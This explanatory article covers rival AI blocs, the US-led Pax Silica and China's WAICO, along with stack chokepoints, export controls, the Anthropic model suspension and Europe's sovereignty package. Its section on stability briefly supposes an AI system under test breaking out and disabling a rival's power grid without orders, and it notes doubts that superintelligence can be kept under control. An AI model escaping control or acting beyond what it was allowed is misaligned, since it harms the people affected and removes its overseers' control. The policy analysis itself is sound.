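# Rival AI blocs: how permissioned and sovereign blocs compete, and whether the arrangement can be stable

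## What AI blocs are and how they formed

An AI bloc is a group of states and companies that share the means of building and running artificial intelligence and limit outsiders' access to them. They may share chips, data centres, trained models, the minerals and electricity these require, or a common set of rules. Two such blocs took formal shape within about seven months. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. By October 2026 the Associated Press was reporting, in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), that other governments might soon have to choose between them.

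The two groups are less alike than the word "bloc" suggests, and nearly every state in either group relies on suppliers it does not control. How the blocs compete, and whether the arrangement can last, depends largely on who can cut off whom, from what, and how quickly.

### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service depends on a series of layers called the AI stack. Minerals and energy are at the bottom, followed by chips, data centres, models and applications, and rules apply at every layer. A layer is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny it to others.

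China has the most leverage over minerals. The political economist Stephen Weymouth observes in *Digital Disintegration* (2025) that China refines most of the world's rare earths and has focused its export controls on strategic raw materials. No country has similar control over electricity, since most countries can generate their own. But cheap and plentiful power is still scarce enough to bargain with, and the Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan offer it to companies that want to build data centres.

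Chips are the layer with the fewest suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the circuits, and is the only maker of the most advanced ones. Weymouth puts Nvidia's share of the GPUs in data centres (the processors that do most AI work) at 92 per cent, and TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 65 per cent. The first figure overstates Nvidia's hold on AI computing, because Google and Amazon design AI chips that are not GPUs. The second covers ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, and TSMC's lead is larger in the most advanced chips. CUDA, the proprietary programming interface that most AI developers use, also strengthens Nvidia's position, because customers who buy a rival's chips may have to rework their software.

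Data centres use chips to supply compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. Weymouth names Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and China's Alibaba Cloud as the dominant providers. A country without large data centres can rent compute from one of them, but on the provider's terms. Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries.

OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek lead his list of model developers. A company that serves a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from its own machines can refuse a customer through its terms of use. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Applications offer fewer chokepoints, though a supplier can make a customer dependent by bundling them into a larger system. Huawei's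 Safe City project in Islamabad, for example, built facial recognition and the tracking of suspects into the local security system, which makes them hard for the police to replace.

The European Union has the most bargaining power in the rules layer. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever the company is based, so developers must comply with it to enter the EU market.

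Companies hold most of the chokepoints, and a government can use one only if it or a partner has legal power over the company that holds it. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia but much less over TSMC and ASML, so it needs allies even in chips, the layer where it is strongest. This is one reason American officials coordinated their limits on chip exports with the Netherlands and Japan.

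### Permissioned and sovereign blocs

In theory, there are two pure types of AI bloc. In a permissioned bloc, a leading power, called the bloc leader, gives states and firms access to chips, compute or models on conditions it sets, and can withdraw that access. A sovereign bloc is a state or coalition that controls enough of its own AI stack to keep working if outsiders cut it off. "Permissioned" is a descriptive label borrowed from computing, where a permissioned network admits only approved users. It is not an established term in international relations, and the governments concerned do not use it to describe themselves. Members of Pax Silica prefer to speak of trusted partners.

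The nearest established concept to an AI bloc is Weymouth's "techno-bloc", a coalition that coordinates control over key AI inputs while excluding others. He argues that governments form these coalitions in response to the power of a few private firms, which he calls "digital warlords". States cannot easily regulate these firms, and no state has all the compute, talent, energy and capital it needs, so governments ally with one another and bring the firms into the coalition. A state may belong to more than one techno-bloc, such as one for compute and another for energy or regulation.

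A permissioned bloc is a techno-bloc in which one member can cut off the others' access. A sovereign coalition of several states would also be a techno-bloc, but its members would control access jointly. A single state that went it alone would fall under what Weymouth calls unilateral measures. His concept separates members from outsiders. The distinction between permissioned and sovereign blocs adds which members depend on which others, and this matters more for whether members stay.

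Sovereignty in this sense also depends on the time period, which claims of "sovereign AI" seldom specify. If every foreign supplier cut off a country tomorrow, chips already in its data centres and models stored on local machines would keep working, but access to models on foreign companies' servers would end at once. The shortage of new chips would begin to cause problems over the following years, as the old ones wore out and became outdated. A country can therefore be self-sufficient for a month but badly exposed over five years.

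Real cases mix sovereignty and dependence. The United States comes closest to sovereignty, with the leading chip designer, the largest clouds and most of the leading model companies under its laws, but it relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. It acts as the bloc leader towards its partners. The United Arab Emirates is an example of a country with permissioned access. In 2025 its authorities agreed to adopt American technology security standards, and offered finance and low-cost energy, in return for leading Nvidia chips. The agreement includes a large campus in Abu Dhabi that American cloud providers operate with the Emirati firm G42. Although the hardware is in the UAE, the Emirati state depends on American consent for further shipments.

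China builds its own stack at home because the United States restricts its access to the most advanced chips and chipmaking machinery. Abroad, Chinese companies sell cloud services and equipment that make partner countries dependent on Chinese technology. Germany is preparing an AI system for its public services that runs OpenAI's technology in the cloud of SAP, a German company. This keeps the data under German control, but the model still belongs to OpenAI. France backs a domestic platform, Mistral Compute, and has expanded its data centres with money from MGX, an Emirati investment fund. Each of these cases would be hard to classify as a single type, so it is more useful to examine each layer of the stack and identify who could stop the service.

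The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues in *Pax Silica* that the coalition also creates a hierarchy among the permissioned members of the US-led system. In its account, the US government concentrates its chip diplomacy on the most advanced chips and leaves markets open for earlier generations. Those sales help Nvidia pay for its next design and so keep a moving lead of about 18 months over China.

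### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is not binding, affirms a shared commitment to economic security and describes a supply chain that starts with energy and critical minerals. According to VOA, the State Department presented the initiative as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to apply pressure, and said that it did not aim to isolate any one country. The Associated Press nonetheless calls China the implicit target. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, told a congressional committee that the defining question is who will control AI's industrial foundations and who will have to depend on those who do, New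 India Abroad reports.

Membership grew slowly at first, then quickly in late June 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January, India in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May. Germany, Greece and the European Union signed on 23 June, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal signed three days later. Italy signed on 31 July. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, lists 25 signatories as of August 2026, which matches these dates if the EU is not counted. Italy was still the latest signatory on the roster in November.

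Published totals differ by a few because people count differently. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the June summit, Jeffrey D. Bean counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, although Taiwan is an observer and has not signed. The Netherlands joined the early discussions but did not sign in its own name. The home governments of TSMC and ASML have therefore not signed the declaration themselves, an odd gap in a coalition about the chip supply chain. Bean also notes common complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and US-centric, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico, though his overall view is favorable.

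In June 2026, 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser document than Pax Silica that deals with wider access to AI, its deployment and the infrastructure for it. Signing it does not make a country a signatory of Pax Silica.

The coalition took a more definite shape on 15 November 2026, when ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the first ten governments to have signed the original declaration: the seven from the Washington summit, plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. No European Union member signed, and neither did the Latin American states that had joined in June.

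In the text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, the ten governments agree on what they want to protect. They define sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They define critical infrastructure as the physical and digital systems on which those supply chains depend, such as ports, energy, communications and logistics networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

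- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation across the stack
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience of AI itself

In the declaration, the ten governments do not promise one another chips, compute or models, or set up a procedure for settling disputes over access. They reaffirm cooperation on their "respective policies" for enforcement, so each government keeps its own. The permissions that make this a permissioned bloc come from American export licences and bilateral agreements like the Emirati one. Pax Silica identifies the partner countries and gives them a place to coordinate.

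Not all members see themselves as holders of permissions. After the signing, Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty". Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes this as protecting technology jointly while depending less on external suppliers. The phrase fairly describes members' relations with suppliers outside the group, but it leaves open what happens if the United States itself withholds something. On the definitions above, that case decides whether a member is sovereign.

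Since the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration has preferred the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call artificial intelligence. The State Department's "SI supply chains", for example, are AI supply chains. In the research literature, superintelligence means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Not all the San Francisco signatories embraced the administration's term, and a footnote to their declaration explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence".

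### WAICO

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the total had reached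 38 by mid-August.

La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* still gave 38 founding states in November, and quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that a Russian government decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. The 38 states have signed the agreement but not necessarily ratified it, so it probably binds far fewer of them so far. The organisation has nevertheless held its first summit, in Beijing, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

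WAICO is a governance body, not a supply network. The RCC, a regional communications organisation of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting an open-source ecosystem. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI, but no known provision obliges China or any other member to deliver chips or compute. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to AI infrastructure, computing power and models for all countries, which suggests that membership does not already provide it. The most concrete offer at the founding conference was President Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

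Large amounts of Chinese technology reach other countries through cloud services, equipment sales and open-weight models, but they reach WAICO members and non-members alike. Any Chinese supply bloc would therefore be found in those contracts and downloads. WAICO is based on a treaty, but China, its host, has not made access to its technology conditional on membership. Pax Silica has only a non-binding declaration, though its leader controls goods that the members badly want.

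Their stated attitudes to outsiders also differ. Chinese officials describe WAICO as open to all, and shortly before the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, invited the American government to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The State Department holds that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the two differ because the Chinese government has to court third countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies. WAICO also gives up little by admitting any country that wants to join, because it distributes no scarce goods.

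Some governments have so far not chosen between the blocs. Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he attended the founding of WAICO in Shanghai. Kazakhstan is a swing state, a country with enough resources or skill that both sides want to work with it and enough freedom to deal with both. The Associated Press calls Kazakhstan a rare example.

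WAICO is legally outside the UN system, as an independent organisation with its own treaty. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, described it as an attempt to shape governance outside that system. But WAICO's members pledge to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative of 2023.

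### Who holds the compute

Membership lists don't show relative strength, so the table gives each power's estimated share of the world's AI compute and the assets it can bargain with. The compute estimates come from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

| | Share of AI compute, November 2025 | Main bargaining assets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | Nvidia's processors, the largest clouds, OpenAI and Anthropic |
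| China | 15% | strategic raw materials, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |
| European Union | 5% | ASML's machines, access to the EU market |
| Everyone else | about 5% (the remainder) | TSMC's factories in Taiwan, chipmaking equipment from Japan, Gulf energy and capital |

The estimates were a year old by November 2026, and "controls" is ambiguous when American companies run data centres in Abu Dhabi, but the order of magnitude is probably right. The compute column doesn't measure the power to obstruct others. The European Union has a fifteenth of the American share, yet the Netherlands could do more damage to everyone's chip supply than most countries with far larger data centres.

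Investment is harder to compare, because the headline sums are promises over several years. In May 2025 a group of American firms that included Google, Oracle and AMD announced $80 billion of joint projects with DataVolt, a Saudi-backed company, including $20 billion for data centres in the United States. In 2026 Kazakhstan's government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, across all sectors. These figures show whom the companies are courting, but they can't be used to calculate shares of world investment.

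Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for a country in the bottom half of the table. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can later restrict the service, hold back the best models or impose bad terms. If it does without them, it risks falling behind in economic and military strength. A permissioned bloc offers such countries dependency on agreed conditions, and the appeal of that offer depends largely on whether they believe the conditions will last.

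### Four senses of stability

People who ask whether a world of AI blocs can be stable may have quite different things in mind. Four senses of the word are worth keeping apart:

- **Peace**: there is no war or major sabotage between blocs.
- **Cohesion**: members stay in their bloc.
- **Balance**: no bloc comes to dominate the others.
- **Control**: AI systems remain under human control.

Cohesion, balance and peace can fail separately. If every partner of the United States stayed loyal, followed the American rules and put its energy and money into the common effort, the bloc might pull so far ahead that China could no longer resist its demands, and balance would be lost even though cohesion had held. A Chinese government that saw this coming might try to sabotage the leading data centres while it still could, in which case the members' loyalty would have helped to break the peace. If several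 members instead left Pax Silica because they resented its conditions, cohesion would have failed, but the rivalry might become calmer or more dangerous, depending on where they went.

Control cuts across the other three, since a bloc can lose control of an AI system even in complete peace. If a system under test in one bloc broke out and disabled part of the other's electricity grid without orders, peace would depend on whether the victims believed it was an accident. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, with this kind of misunderstanding in mind. According to VOA, it was not yet operational in mid-November.

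## The case for a permissioned bloc under one leader

Advocates of a permissioned bloc argue that a coalition with one clear leader can stay ahead of China long enough to make advanced AI safe, and can then settle the terms on which other countries use it. The Trump administration made its own version of this argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposing to turn the American advantage in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

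Two proposals from 2024 have a similar logic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for an "entente" of democracies. They would secure the chip supply chain, keep adversaries away from it, build military superiority with AI, and share the benefits with a growing circle of countries. At the University of Cambridge, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies build frontier models together. The administration invites "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", while Amodei and Belfield have democracies in mind. Put together, their arguments run in five steps:

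1. The United States and a few allies hold the chokepoints of the chip supply chain.
2. If they act together, they can keep a lead over China.
3. The lead gives them time to make AI safe, and bargaining power.
4. A share of the benefits draws other countries in.
5. Rivals eventually do better by accepting the bloc's terms than by competing.

### From chokepoints to a settlement

Belfield finds that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of nuclear exporters) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the whole policy. Stockpiling offers little protection against a ban, because chips soon become outdated. The argument holds only while the best models need huge numbers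 of the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges this assumption and concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his case.

Any one of the five governments could undermine the policy by selling what the others withhold. The administration therefore wants partners to follow American export controls and "not backfill". It proposes to penalize those that do with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. This assumes that allies either share the American fear of China or fear American penalties more than they mind losing sales. Belfield relies mostly on the shared fear, while the administration relies on both. How long the lead lasts then depends on how fast China can build its own supply chain.

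A lead over China gives the bloc time for safety work only if the bloc leader can make its own companies wait. Suppose the bloc's best developer is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one. It could test a new model for six months before releasing it and still be six months ahead. But if another American company is only two months behind, the first developer would lose its domestic lead long before the tests were finished. The American government has begun to acquire the power to impose such delays. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried describes an executive order of June 2026 that requires AI companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. The administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 while federal agencies evaluated it.

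The bloc can attract other countries only if its offer is better than China's. The administration calls a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send customers to rivals. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to the text printed in Tulsa Today. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

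Amodei hoped that the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival government values full independence in AI at 100, sees a 30 per cent chance of catching up, and expects the effort to cost 10. Competing is then worth 20 (0.3 × 100 − 10). If the bloc's terms are worth 40 if it keeps its promises and nothing if it doesn't, the rival should accept only if it thinks the bloc is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its promises.

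Tighter export controls might leave the rival with only a 20 per cent chance of catching up. Competing would then be worth 10, and the rival should accept the bloc's offer if it thought the bloc more than 25 per cent likely to keep its word. But the same controls may convince the rival that the bloc will never treat it fairly, which would make it less willing to accept. A rival that expects to lose can also threaten sabotage or force. Belfield lists such coercion as one of the rival's three options, along with acquiescence and a negotiated agreement.

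### The American AI export programme

The administration's main instrument for sharing benefits is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* sets out a policy of extending American leadership and making other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world".

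Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the terms of the programme. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for sectors such as health care. Each consortium names a target country or region, identifies its foreign competitors there and explains how the sale would serve American interests. The commerce secretary chooses the consortia after consulting other departments. He presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value originates in the United States. Foreign companies may join unless they are based in China or under Chinese ownership or control. The chosen consortia may receive priority in export licensing, referrals for federal finance, and introductions to foreign governments.

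Consortia had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 on 16 November, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports, and set 30 November as the opening date for applications from "on-demand" consortia, which need to supply only the layers that a particular deal requires.

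Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Selling Nvidia chips to a customer who would have bought them anyway does not bring anyone new into the bloc. The Commerce Department partly addresses this by favouring markets where American involvement could decide whether buyers choose American or Chinese technology. But the 33 designations are only offers, and a better measure of success will be how many buyers the programme wins who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier.

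The programme also treats partner countries mainly as customers. They may get a package sooner or on better credit terms, but American officials alone decide which packages qualify.

### A joint project to build frontier models

Belfield's "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would give allies a larger role. In 2024 he estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and projected that this would rise to $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The cluster of chips would cost about ten times as much as the run. Few companies could pay that, so governments and companies would pool their money. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the costs, and larger contributors get earlier access and more of the technology. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. Allied money may also be less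 necessary than he expected, since Fried anticipates hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into frontier AI as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public.

The project would grow in five phases:

- **Agreement.** The governments choose partners and commit money. Because other buyers will already have ordered the current generation of chips, the project promises in advance to buy the next one.
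- **Pilot.** It builds a cluster, probably in the United States under American security, and trains a frontier model. Members use the model through a central online service, or licensed bodies in each country receive its trained parameters.
- **Expansion.** Every one or two years the members decide whether to pay for a bigger cluster.
- **Consolidation.** The remaining private and national frontier projects join.
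- **Agreements with adversaries.** China stays outside, but the project becomes a place where it could monitor what the bloc is training.

Belfield would keep it legal to train a frontier model independently, but manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else for a set period. They could sell those chips more widely once the project had moved on to the next generation. Private developers could still build smaller models or adapt the project's own. The project would also solve the problem of the second company two months behind, because potential rivals would be partners in the same training run.

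He ranks the allied project above a private one and a purely American one on five of his seven criteria: legitimacy, safety, avoidance of a race, peace, and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and the one for legitimacy assumes that the members are democracies. Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so a joint project among its current members would have a weaker claim to democratic consent.

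### Leadership and decisive advantage

A government can want to lead a coalition without wanting the power to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious view, the dominance doctrine. Its holders believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, so even a small lead would keep widening and nobody could catch up. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that could disable its opponents' forces, possibly including their nuclear deterrents. The doctrine also depends on the operators keeping superintelligence under control, which other experts in the same survey think unlikely.

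A coalition would be useful even if AI never produced a decisive weapon, because better chips and models would attract partners and strengthen its bargaining position. China could reject the terms of a bloc with an ordinary lead and remain secure, though poorer, but it could not safely refuse a bloc with a decisive advantage.

Some supporters of a led bloc move between the two ideas. Amodei wrote that democracies might turn AI superiority into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a non-proliferation regime. But by then China could do little if the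 United States broke its promise, so China might trust a deal least when American power is at its height.

The administration's language is ambiguous about whether the goal is military supremacy or market leadership. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a White House statement (2025) that America must remain "the dominant force in artificial intelligence". He also spoke of a world that "continues to run on American technology", which sounds more like market leadership.

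Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than an American one, because a leader could hardly hide plans for a surprise attack from allies and companies. The point about secrecy is plausible, but a rival also has to worry about what the bloc could do openly, and allied money and talent would let it do more.

### Trusting a leader that members cannot check

Even a member that shares the leader's aims has to trust it not to change the conditions later. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no way to filter its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, and Fried says the motive for imposing them was non-proliferation. A French official council on AI still called the episode "the materialization of the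 kill switch".

The November chip rule raised the same problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop restricted countries from using American chips remotely through data centres elsewhere. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule imposes new licence requirements on advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and disrupts business for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. The Bureau released the rule on 15 November, the day all three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration.

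Defenders of a led bloc can reply that the power to withdraw access is essential. Without it, the leader could not stop a member from misusing a dangerous model or renting chips to a Chinese company. But the leader could use the same power against a member that had merely annoyed it, so members want some protection.

Shared governance is one possible protection. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution, and thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the American government to decide and the allies to have what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object or leave. A threat to leave is serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, which both hold chokepoints, but much weaker from a country that has already handed over its main contribution. Britain and Canada gave research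 and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States then excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Contracts with American companies offer members little protection, because a company has to obey an export order whatever it has promised its customers. A useful guarantee would have to come from the American government. The guarantee could define the grounds for suspension, set a notice period, and let members keep using the chips and models they already have. The United States could still break it, but doing so would visibly damage American credibility, and members would have some time to prepare.

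Hardware could make a guarantee harder to break. Belfield describes two relevant designs. With remote enforcement, a chip slows down or stops unless another party regularly renews its digital certificate, so one party controls the chip. With multiparty control, chips begin a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Members can then veto the leader's large training runs, but the leader can also veto theirs.

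To protect members from a sudden cut-off, the bloc could require several governments to approve it. Suppose *n* governments hold keys, and *k* of them must sign before a member's chips switch off. If *k* is at least 2, no government can revoke access alone, and if *k* is at most *n* − 1, no government can block a revocation alone. Meeting both conditions takes at least three keyholders. If the leader and the member were the only two, requiring both signatures would let the member veto its own punishment. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, the United States would have to persuade two other governments. Members would still have to trust that an American-designed chip had no hidden switch, and they would still need American consent to buy the next generation.

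## The case for sovereign stacks and open models

Shared keys and notice periods could soften an American cut-off, but the United States would still decide who gets the next generation of chips. Advocates of sovereign stacks would rather have no gatekeeper. They argue that a world of several self-sufficient AI powers would be fairer, because no government could set the terms for everyone else, and safer, because one government's decision could not shut down hospitals and power grids in another country. Of the four senses of stability, they care most about balance.

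Supporters of sovereign stacks and open models want different things. The Chinese government defends a state's right to choose its AI suppliers, and the European Union wants to own more of its stack. Several independent authors think a country can own its AI simply by downloading an open-weight model.

### China's doctrine of digital sovereignty

The Chinese government first claimed sovereignty over the internet to keep things out. It set out its policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describes how the policy drove out Google and Yahoo and tightened state control over information.

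In July 2026 Chinese diplomats presented a broader principle, "digital sovereignty", to the United Nations. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that every country may choose its own AI path and products, and that nobody should force it to take sides. The ministry condemns technological monopolies and "exclusionary arrangements", which probably means American export controls and Pax Silica, though it names neither. It also objects to companies governing in place of states and to small groups of countries making rules for the rest.

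Xi (2026) made the same case to developing countries in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech he gave in Shanghai the day after WAICO was founded. He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not "a solo performance by a single country". He encouraged open source and promised an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI application centres with six regional organisations.

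The Chinese doctrine of digital sovereignty is about a country's freedom to choose, but a free choice can still leave the country dependent. A government that bought its whole stack from Huawei and could not run it without Huawei's engineers would have exercised its sovereignty in this sense, but it could not survive a cut-off.

The Chinese government also decides whose sovereignty counts. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, specialist Johanna Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, even though it often calls for respect for other cultures.

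### Europe's technological sovereignty package

The European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package on 3 June 2026. The American suspension of Anthropic's models followed nine days later. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* argues that the suspension did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy communication could have.

The centrepiece is the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Its explanatory memorandum reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign providers control over 70 per cent. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and to make public bodies assess how much foreign control is acceptable in each cloud service they use.

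The law would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. The table shows the requirements for each level, along with the Commission's estimates of how much public-sector data belongs there, as reported in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. It also includes Blancato's (2026) judgements on whether the big American providers could qualify, from *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center.

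| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector data | Could American providers qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | No remote shutdown by a non-EU state | 20% | Possibly, through partnerships with a European majority owner |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | 9% | Only if the Commission grants an exception |
| 4 | Full EU control, including the supply chain | 1% | No |

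Level 2 addresses the kill switch directly, but it's also the part of the law that is easiest to doubt. A provider under foreign control would have to guarantee that its service will continue and that foreign sanctions and trade controls can't affect it, but an American company can't promise to disobey an American export order. A European majority owner could keep the servers running, but if it relied on an American partner's software, it would still need that partner's updates.

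Chips are a bigger gap. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) puts the EU's share of world chip production at under 10 per cent and describes it as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the advanced chips that AI needs. A second proposed law, the Chips Act 2.0, would support a European factory to make them. Blancato expects only a modest effect on manufacturing, because Europe's share has hardly moved since the 1990s.

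Europe's planned investment is also small for an attempt at self-sufficiency. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open source. Most of these figures are targets for combined public and private investment. They total €422 billion, or a little under $500 billion, over about a decade. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* uses an estimate that the five largest American cloud companies plan to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026 alone.

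Commission President Ursula von der Leyen seems to have accepted this. In September 2026 she said Europe needed its own computing capacity, above all for national security, but did not have to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. The EU is therefore trying to protect its essential services from a cut-off, and is no longer really trying to become a third frontier power.

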